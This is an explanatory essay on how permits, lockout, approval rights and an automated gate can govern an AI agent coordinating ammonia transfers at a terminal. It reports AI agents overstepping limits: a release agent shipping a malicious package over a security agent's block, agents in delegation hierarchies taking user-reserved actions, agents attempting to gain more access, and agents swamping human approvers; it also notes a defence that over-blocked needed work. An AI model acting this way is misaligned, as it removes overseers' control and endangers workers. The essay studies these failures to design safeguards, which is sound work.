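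A good final result can hide a failure along the way. In one negotiation, both sides recorded the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten outcome checks, but the seller's agent scored four out of ten for conduct because it had revealed confidential information about the cause of the fault. Similarly, a ship can leave the terminal fully loaded and on time even though its crew skipped the required leak test when connecting the hose.

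The study shows which failures occur, but not how often they would occur elsewhere. AI agents did much of the tagging and people checked as much of it as they could, so some failures may have been missed. Each model also ran with software designed for it, so the model's effects are hard to separate from the software's.

In one software release, an agent responsible for security found a malicious package and sent the message "BLOCK". The agent responsible for the release shipped the package anyway, because the message could not stop the release. A ship-loading crew that radios an objection to the terminal's agent is in the same position if the pump can start without the crew's agreement.

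## How cross-team actions are permitted or blocked

Teams in process plants have long been able to block one another's work. Permits record what each team may do, locks hold equipment still, and tables show which jobs may run at the same time. The ammonia terminal's gate needs information from all three. It also needs rules for who may request, approve, stop and restart an action.

### Permits, locks and tables of operations

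A permit authorizes specific work at a specific place, for a limited time and under stated conditions. It usually lists the equipment, hazards and precautions, and is signed by the person who issues it and the person who accepts it. *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* (2005), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes good practice for the petroleum, chemical and allied industries.

If the job changes, the old permit no longer covers it. SafeContractor's *Guidance Note 12* advises that only a permit's authorised originator may amend or cancel it. Under this rule, an agent can't change a permit to clean a valve into a permit to remove it.

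*ISMS-CR* (Kamble, Dangle and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital permit system for Indian railway workshops. The software checks each request for expired, duplicate or overlapping permits, and then a safety officer and the person in charge of the area review and sign it. The safety officer can also suspend or revoke a permit. In a test with simulated records, the average approval time fell from 15.4 minutes on paper to 5.5 minutes with the digital system. The test did not measure whether people caught dangerous combinations of jobs more often. Software can easily find two permits for the same place and time, but that check could miss a conflict like the one on Piper Alpha, where the two jobs were on different floors.

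A permit also can't physically keep a valve closed, so crews use locks. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, a US workplace safety rule, applies when people service equipment that could start unexpectedly or release stored energy. Workers must lock a device such as a line valve or circuit breaker in the safe position and check that the isolation works before they begin. Parts of a site like the ammonia terminal could fall under separate US rules for marine terminals, but the method would work there too.

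Under the rule, push buttons, selector switches and other parts of a control circuit do not count as isolating devices. A software setting that bars the agent from starting a pump does not isolate the pump either, because another program or a person at the local panel can still start it. The terminal's records should therefore describe a line as isolated only when somebody has locked its valves.

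When several people work on the same equipment, they can use a group lockbox. Operators lock the valves and put the keys in the box. Each worker then adds a personal lock to the box and takes it off when they stop working, so nobody can reach the keys until the last worker has finished. OSHA requires each worker in a group to attach a personal lock or tag, and requires a single coordinator if there is more than one crew. Under an OSHA interpretation, the workers must also have the opportunity to verify the isolation.

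Normally, only the worker who attached a lock may remove it. If that worker has gone home with the key, the employer may remove the lock under a documented procedure. The employer must first verify that the worker is not on site and then make all reasonable efforts to contact them. The employer must also ensure that the worker knows about the removal before they return to work. An agent could help find the worker, but a missing entry in the badge system doesn't prove that nobody is inside a tank.

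Locks protect the people working on the equipment, but they don't show other teams which safeguard they have lost. For that, plants can use a table of operations, which offshore companies often call a matrix of permitted operations. For the terminal, part of it might look like this, assuming the tank has no second relief valve in service:

| | Load a ship | Loading line open for work | Relief valve removed | Level trip bypassed |
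|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fill the tank** | Yes | Only with two closed valves between them | No | Only with the level controller in automatic |
| **Load a ship** | | No | Only to empty the tank | Yes |
| **Loading line open for work** | | | Only with the tank empty | Yes |
| **Relief valve removed** | | | | Only with the tank empty |

The table makes common conflicts easy to find, but it covers only pairs. Suppose the berth has three escape routes and three jobs each block a different one. Any two of these jobs leave one route open, but all three together trap the crew. Adding every group of three would make the table much larger, since twenty operations form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The gate therefore also has to test each new job against the safety constraints and everything else under way.

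### Who may request, execute, override, stop and restart

Giving an agent "control of the pumps" combines several rights that different people should hold. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) separates four kinds of authority for robots that ask one another for help. If a delivery robot needs another robot to open a secure door, for example, the scheme specifies whether the first robot may ask, whether the second may carry out the request, whether the request may override the second robot's other work, and who must be able to see a record of it.

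A robot may be permitted to ask another robot for an action, but that robot need not comply. Authority also does not pass along a chain of requests. For example, a ship's agent may ask the terminal's agent for ammonia, and the terminal's agent may order a transfer from the factory, but this does not entitle the ship's agent to order the transfer.

Qin and colleagues compared their design with a central controller and with a design that split each robot into four agents, using 100 simulated runs of each. Conflicts over authority averaged 1.0 a run in their design, 3.8 with the central controller and 8.1 with the split robots. Their design completed 93 per cent of tasks and the central controller 94 per cent. The researchers built both alternatives and acknowledge that this favours their design. The simulation also did not model the physical behaviour of the robots.

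Under the scheme, a robot that loses its authority still finishes its current action, because the change takes effect only at its next request. This would be unsafe at the terminal. If the tank's pressure relief failed ten minutes into a 40-minute transfer, the pump would add another 150 cubic metres before the agent's loss of authority took effect. The terminal therefore needs separate rights to stop and restart an action.

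For example, the agent could be allowed to stop a transfer when a gas detector shows a leak, while only the supervisor could restart it. A policy program outside the agent could enforce these permissions. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for such a program for company software and a way to evaluate it. The program answers each request with a decision and, if a policy requires it, an obligation such as getting a person's approval. The researchers work for SuperAgentX AI.

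The right to stop and the right to restart should differ because an unnecessary stop usually causes a delay, whereas a mistaken restart can send more ammonia to the leak. But stopping the flow to a ship can overfill the tank (U-7), so the agent's right to stop should cover only sequences the analysts have checked.

| Right | Who has it at the terminal | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent, the supervisor and the crews | A request by itself changes nothing in the plant. |
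| Execute | The crew or controller that the permit names | It covers only the stated work, and a crew may refuse. |
| Override | The supervisor and an engineer together | It covers one constraint on one occasion, and never a worker's personal lock. |
| Stop | Anyone on site, the agent, the gate and the protection systems | The stop follows a sequence that analysts have checked. |
| Restart | The supervisor, after the affected teams agree | Somebody must first find and remove the reason for the stop. |

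The right to override lets its holder replace a constraint with another temporary protection. It is separate from an emergency departure, for which nuclear plants have their own procedure. Owners of affected equipment also need a right to consent, and the gate checks for their consent before it lets anyone execute an order.

### How the gate decides

When the agent requests a cross-team action, the gate works through eight steps:

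1. **Find what the action affects.** The gate uses the terminal's list of connections, including shared power supplies, openings on other floors and safeguards that the action would disable. It also looks for people in the area.
2. **Find the owners.** Each item on the list has a named team, and each team has a named person on duty.
3. **Read the current permits and isolations.** This includes suspended work and permits for jobs that have not started yet.
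4. **Test the combination.** The gate checks the new action together with everything it found in the previous step against the safety constraints.
5. **Ask for consent.** Owners see the combined effect of the work, as well as the order for their own equipment.
6. **Issue a permit.** The permit states the equipment, the amount or duration, the conditions and the time at which it expires.
7. **Check again just before the action starts.** The gate repeats the test with fresh readings and the latest permits.
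8. **Revoke the permit if a condition changes.** The equipment then goes to a safe state that the analysts have chosen beforehand.

The fourth step is what separates this procedure from the checks on single orders. Let *s* be the current state of the plant, *A* the set of actions with permits and isolations in force, *a* the new action, *C* the set of constraints and *O(a)* the owners whose consent it needs. The gate may issue a permit only if

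$$\forall c \in C:\; c(s,\, A \cup \{a\}) \quad \text{and} \quad \forall o \in O(a):\; \text{consent}_o(a).$$

In words, every constraint must hold for all the actions together, and every owner must agree. Once the gate has issued a permit to switch the level controller to manual, that job is in *A*, even if the crew has not started. A request to bypass the level trip then fails the test. The gate must process requests one at a time, or it could approve both requests before recording either.

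The gate needs to check again before execution because the facts may change after approval. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of software methods, that a delayed operation can remain pending after its approval is no longer valid. One surveyed system identifies the exact object an action will affect before authorizing the action, then confirms at the moment of use that the action reaches that object. At the terminal, the gate could similarly confirm that the open route leads to the tank on the permit, but a person still has to confirm that the line is closed (C-2.1).

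When a permit expires, its holder should lose the right to act, but nobody should lose protection. If a maintenance permit expires at 6 p.m., the crew must stop working, but the line may still be open. The gate must keep blocking transfers until the crew hands the line back. The terminal's old maintenance software didn't make this distinction, so it could show a task as closed while a flange was still open.

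### When an owner does not answer

Silence must count as a refusal when an action would start something hazardous. Google's quota program shows why. It treated the absence of objections as permission, but its notices had reached nobody. If the owner doesn't answer within ten minutes, the gate can send the request to a named deputy and then to the supervisor. The supervisor may find somebody competent to answer but may not treat silence as consent.

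The same default would be dangerous for an action that reduces a hazard, so the terminal needs different responses for different situations:

| Situation | What happens if the owner is silent |
|---|---|
| A transfer has not started. | It does not start, and the request lapses after an hour. |
| The tank is filling and the permit is about to expire. | The controller closes the inlet. |
| A crew has not confirmed that it has left a line. | The line stays locked. |
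| Pressure relief fails while the tank holds ammonia. | The terminal carries out its prepared response (R-3) without asking for new consent. |

Even then, the terminal may not empty the tank through a loading line that nobody has confirmed closed (C-2.1).

### A transfer without the relief valve

Suppose the maintenance team has emptied the tank, purged it of ammonia vapour and removed its relief valve for testing. The permit requires the tank to stay empty until the relief valve is reinstalled. Two technicians are working on top of the tank, and their personal locks secure the group lockbox that holds the key to the inlet valve.

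A ship arrives a day early to collect 200 cubic metres of ammonia. The ship-loading team needs the ammonia in the tank before it can load the ship, so the agent requests a transfer from the factory. At five cubic metres a minute, the transfer would take 40 minutes.

The gate determines that the transfer affects the tank, the two technicians and the opening where the relief valve used to be. Operations is responsible for the tank, and maintenance for the work on the valve. The gate blocks the transfer because it would fill a tank that has no pressure relief (U-4) and could release ammonia where the technicians are working.

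The refusal goes to the agent, the supervisor and all three teams, with the reason and the name of the maintenance permit. The ship-loading crew can then tell the ship to wait. If the gate had mistakenly approved the transfer, the locks on the inlet would still have stopped it.

The tank also has a second relief valve, which the team had left out of service. The supervisor asks whether it can protect the tank for the day. The team first has to prove that:

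- The second valve can release enough vapour to protect the tank by itself, including during a fire.
- Its last test is still valid, and it opens at the right pressure.
- Every valve on the path from the tank through the second relief valve to its outlet is open and locked open.
- A blank flange seals the opening left by the first valve, and a leak test shows that the seal holds.

An engineer checks the first two points against the valve's documents, and a technician checks the other two at the tank. The gate should not accept the agent's statement that "backup relief is available", because a relief valve can be listed in the equipment register even when a closed valve below it stops it from working.

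The maintenance supervisor who issued the original permit now amends it. The amended permit no longer requires the tank to be empty, but it forbids anyone from disturbing the second relief valve or removing the blank flange while the tank holds ammonia. The technicians leave the top of the tank, and each removes their own lock. Operators then retrieve the key, unlock the inlet and notify the affected crews.

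The ship-loading crew connects the ship, and somebody confirms at every opening that the loading line is closed. This gives the terminal a way to empty the tank if the second valve later fails. Operations and maintenance consent to the transfer, and the gate issues this permit:

| Part of the permit | Entry |
|---|---|
| Work | Transfer 200 cubic metres from the factory to the tank |
| Rate | No more than five cubic metres a minute |
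| Start | Between 14.00 and 14.30 |
| Expiry | 15.15 |
| Conditions | Second relief valve in service; blank flange sealed; nobody on top of the tank; ship connected and loading line confirmed closed |
| Response if a condition fails | Close the tank's inlet, then restore relief or empty the tank to the ship |

At 14.05 the gate checks the conditions again, and the transfer starts. It ends at 14.45 if nothing goes wrong. Loading the ship at one cubic metre a minute then takes three hours and 20 minutes, until 18.05. The transfer permit expires long before that, but the second relief valve must stay in service as long as the tank holds ammonia.

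Suppose that at 14.25, when the tank contains 100 cubic metres, a position switch shows that somebody has closed the valve below the second relief valve. The gate revokes the permit and the controller closes the inlet, which takes a minute and lets in another five cubic metres. Revoking the permit stops the filling but leaves 105 cubic metres in a tank without pressure relief.

Reopening the valve is probably the quickest remedy, if somebody can reach it safely. Otherwise the terminal has to send the ammonia to the ship, which takes an hour and 45 minutes. The gate must not revoke the permission to load the ship at the same time, because that would block the ammonia's way out.

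If the transfer goes as planned, the tested relief valve can return the next day. Removing the blank flange opens the tank, so the crew first confirms that the tank is empty, purges it and puts its locks back on. The technicians then install the valve, test the joint for leaks and check that the valve's path is open. An operator inspects the work with them before accepting the tank back.

Each technician then removes their own lock, and the affected crews hear that the locks are off. The gate lifts the maintenance restrictions only after both teams have signed the handback. If the shift ends before the valve is in place, the permit becomes "suspended", the restrictions remain, and the outgoing crew transfers its lock protection to the incoming crew.

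OSHA also has a sequence for testing equipment with the power on during a repair. Workers clear away their tools, move everyone out of the area, remove the locks and run the test. They then switch off the power and put the locks back before continuing the repair. An agent must not treat the temporary removal of a lock during such a test as a handback.

### Authority that widens in delegation

The supervisor might tell the terminal's agent to prepare the ship but not to start loading until the relief valve is back. If the agent passes this task to another agent as "get the ship loaded this afternoon", the second agent receives the goal without the condition.

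In *MASDRIFT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens in software. They wrote 600 office tasks, each with work the agents had to do and actions the user had reserved. In one task, the agents had to check vendor payments and prepare a batch, but they were not allowed to issue any payment before the user approved it. The agents had tools for both the assigned work and the reserved actions, and nobody tried to trick them.

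A single agent carried out a reserved action in 0.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 0.7 per cent for networks of equal agents and 11.7 per cent for hierarchies, where supervising agents divided the work and passed it down. The rate in hierarchies rose from 2.7 per cent with one level of supervisors to 19.8 per cent with three. Hierarchies also completed the most tasks, 97.1 per cent compared with 86.1 per cent for networks, so a company that looked only at finished work would choose the riskiest arrangement.

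When the user's condition was lost, it was lost at the first handoff more than 70 per cent of the time. Extra levels in the hierarchy gave more agents the chance to act after that. Agents took reserved actions in 24.9 per cent of tasks when GPT-5.6 Sol led teams of the smaller, cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, about 9 per cent when every agent was Nano, and 1.0 per cent when every agent was Sol. Sol often lost the condition too, but usually did not take reserved actions once it was missing.

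Xu and colleagues compared two defences. In the first, a separate AI agent turned the user's original request into a policy, and a monitor checked every action against it. In the second, each agent passed a policy to the next and could narrow it but not widen it. The second defence eliminated reserved actions, but it blocked up to 54.5 per cent of the necessary tool calls because agents narrowed the policy too far. The first blocked at most 3.5 per cent of them, and reduced reserved actions without eliminating them.

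The test used synthetic office tasks, and in the main runs software approved every confirmation request. The results therefore can't show how often people would stop a bad order at a plant. Still, the comparison supports giving the terminal's gate direct access to the supervisor's original instruction and the current permits, rather than having it rely on a summary that has passed through several agents.

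### Who may ask for several people's approval

Some actions, such as overriding a relief constraint, should need approval from more than one person. An agent that can request this approval could keep asking until the approvers agree.

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft system in which more than 20 AI agents help manage a cloud provider's network. The agents can read information, but changes to the network go through fixed programs that people have reviewed. If a change needs approval from several people, the agents "cannot initiate" the approval process.

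The team responsible for each tool writes its own access policy, and the system denies anything that no policy allows. Platform-wide limits still apply to every team. This arrangement would suit the terminal, where the operations team knows the pumps and the maintenance team knows the valves. But the combined test has to be a site-wide limit, because each team could write a sensible policy for its own equipment and still miss the conflict.

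Malik and colleagues report no unauthorized changes in eight months of use. The system detected 47 attempts by agents to gain more access and blocked them all. It wrongly refused 0.3 per cent of legitimate operations. These are the developers' own figures. They show that the system detected no changes that broke its policies, but authorized changes could still have been bad.

The terminal's agent has to request ordinary transfers, because directing the work is its job. It should not be able to ask to override a safety constraint. It can report that the relief valve is delaying a ship, and a person can then decide whether the delay justifies asking an engineer and both team leaders for a temporary arrangement.

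### Why two AI approvers are not two people

The terminal might try to save time by having two AI systems approve each request. Suppose each misses 5 per cent of bad orders. If their mistakes are independent, both miss

$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025,$$

or 0.25 per cent. But if they have the same blind spots, both can miss the full 5 per cent, which is 20 times as many. For two approvers with the same miss rate *p*, and a correlation *ρ* between their mistakes, the general formula is

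$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\, p\,(1-p).$$

If *p* is 5 per cent and *ρ* is 0.5, about 26 of every 1,000 bad orders get past both approvers, compared with two or three if the approvers were independent.

Two copies of the same language model are likely to share mistakes, and even different models may both approve a transfer if they read the same maintenance record and it omits an open flange. A second AI system can still catch a miscalculated volume or a forgotten permit, but the terminal should treat it as another automatic check.

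Two people are not necessarily independent either, since the second may sign because the first did, or both may trust the same drawing. In the relief-valve case, the engineer and the technician add protection because they examine different things. The technician can find a closed valve that is missing from the documents, and the engineer can see that an open valve is too small for the tank. Each is also responsible for the decision and can refuse to take part.

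### Approval fatigue

An agent can request permits faster than people can check them. HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* warns of an overload of permits at the start of a shift, and recommends spreading them out or having more people authorise them at busy times. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that AI agents can similarly overload human oversight before anyone can intervene.

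Suppose two approvers at the terminal each need 15 minutes to check a permit, including a walk to the equipment. Together they can check eight permits an hour. If the agent sends 12 at 6 a.m. and everyone expects answers by 7, they have ten minutes for each. They will probably skip the walk, which is the step that could reveal an open flange.

Hurrying can cancel most of the benefit of a second approver. If one careful person misses 5 per cent of bad orders, two working independently miss 0.25 per cent. If hurrying raises each person's miss rate to 20 per cent, the two together miss 4 per cent, almost as many as one careful person alone.

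A faster permit form helps little if the inspection takes most of the time. Kamble and colleagues measured 5.5 minutes per permit, and at that rate one person would need two hours and 45 minutes to approve 30 permits. HSE advises plants that introduce electronic permits to assess the risks of the change and to train people in the permit process as well as the software.

The gate can help by accepting no more requests than the approvers can inspect and holding the next job when the queue is full. Approvers can concentrate on cross-team work and conflicting evidence because routine transfers already proceed without approval if they pass every check. The agent can also schedule work so that permits come due throughout the day.

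### Deadlock

Teams can also block each other even when everyone follows the rules. Suppose the maintenance team has the site's only crane and needs the ship-loading crew to clear the berth before the crane can lift a pump across. The ship-loading crew can't leave until the crane has lifted a heavy hose into place, so neither team can proceed.

The terminal can often prevent deadlock by having each team reserve everything it needs before starting, or by requiring every team to reserve the berth before the crane. The agent can also check the planned jobs for circular waiting. A deadlock may still occur when a job changes, so one supervisor needs the authority to decide which team gives way.

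Software can often break a deadlock by cancelling one task and returning its data to an earlier state. But a crane holding a pump in the air can't simply lose its permission, because the crew first has to put the load down in a safe place. The terminal should therefore let a permit expire only into a state the equipment can reach, and keep other people away until the equipment gets there.

### Emergency stops

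Anyone at the terminal must be able to call for an emergency stop without waiting for an owner, an approver or the agent. They should be able to do so from a physical control that does not depend on the agent's network. The stop still needs a prepared sequence, because stopping one part of a plant can make another more dangerous.

*ARC-2* (2026) warns that withdrawing a robot's authorization is different from stopping it safely. A robot that loses authorization while moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair could harm the patient by letting go. The proposal includes a limited operating mode and a handover to a qualified person, who receives the robot's current state and the reason for the handover. A breach of a hard safety limit may still require an immediate stop.

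*ARC-2* also cites the international standard ISO 13850, under which an emergency stop can't substitute for other safeguards. At the terminal, a stop button doesn't justify removing the level trip or leaving a line unlocked. People may press it too late, and it can't remove ammonia that has already reached an open flange.

If the stop affects a ship, the order of the steps matters. Closing the ship's valve while the terminal's loading pump is running can raise the pressure in the hose, and stopping the pump before the factory's delivery has stopped can overfill the tank. The prepared sequence should close the tank's inlet and stop the factory's delivery, then stop the loading pump, and close the ship's valve last. But if the hose has burst, continued pumping adds to the release, so the terminal needs another sequence that stops the loading pump and closes the tank's inlet at the same time.

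No single agent controls all this equipment. *The Law of Stop* (2026) makes the same point about AI services that depend on several companies, and argues for an interruption plan that binds every party whose cooperation is needed to stop the service. Before loading, the terminal, the factory and the ship can agree on a similar plan that covers the signals, the order of actions and what each party does if communication fails. They should test the connection before ammonia flows.

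After an emergency stop, the gate suspends every permission to start or continue ordinary work and leaves all locks and restrictions in force. A prepared action that is making the plant safe, such as emptying a tank that has no pressure relief, may continue. The supervisor must then find out why the stop happened, and the owners must inspect the affected equipment. The agent may propose a restart, but each transfer needs a new permit because people may have moved valves by hand during the emergency.
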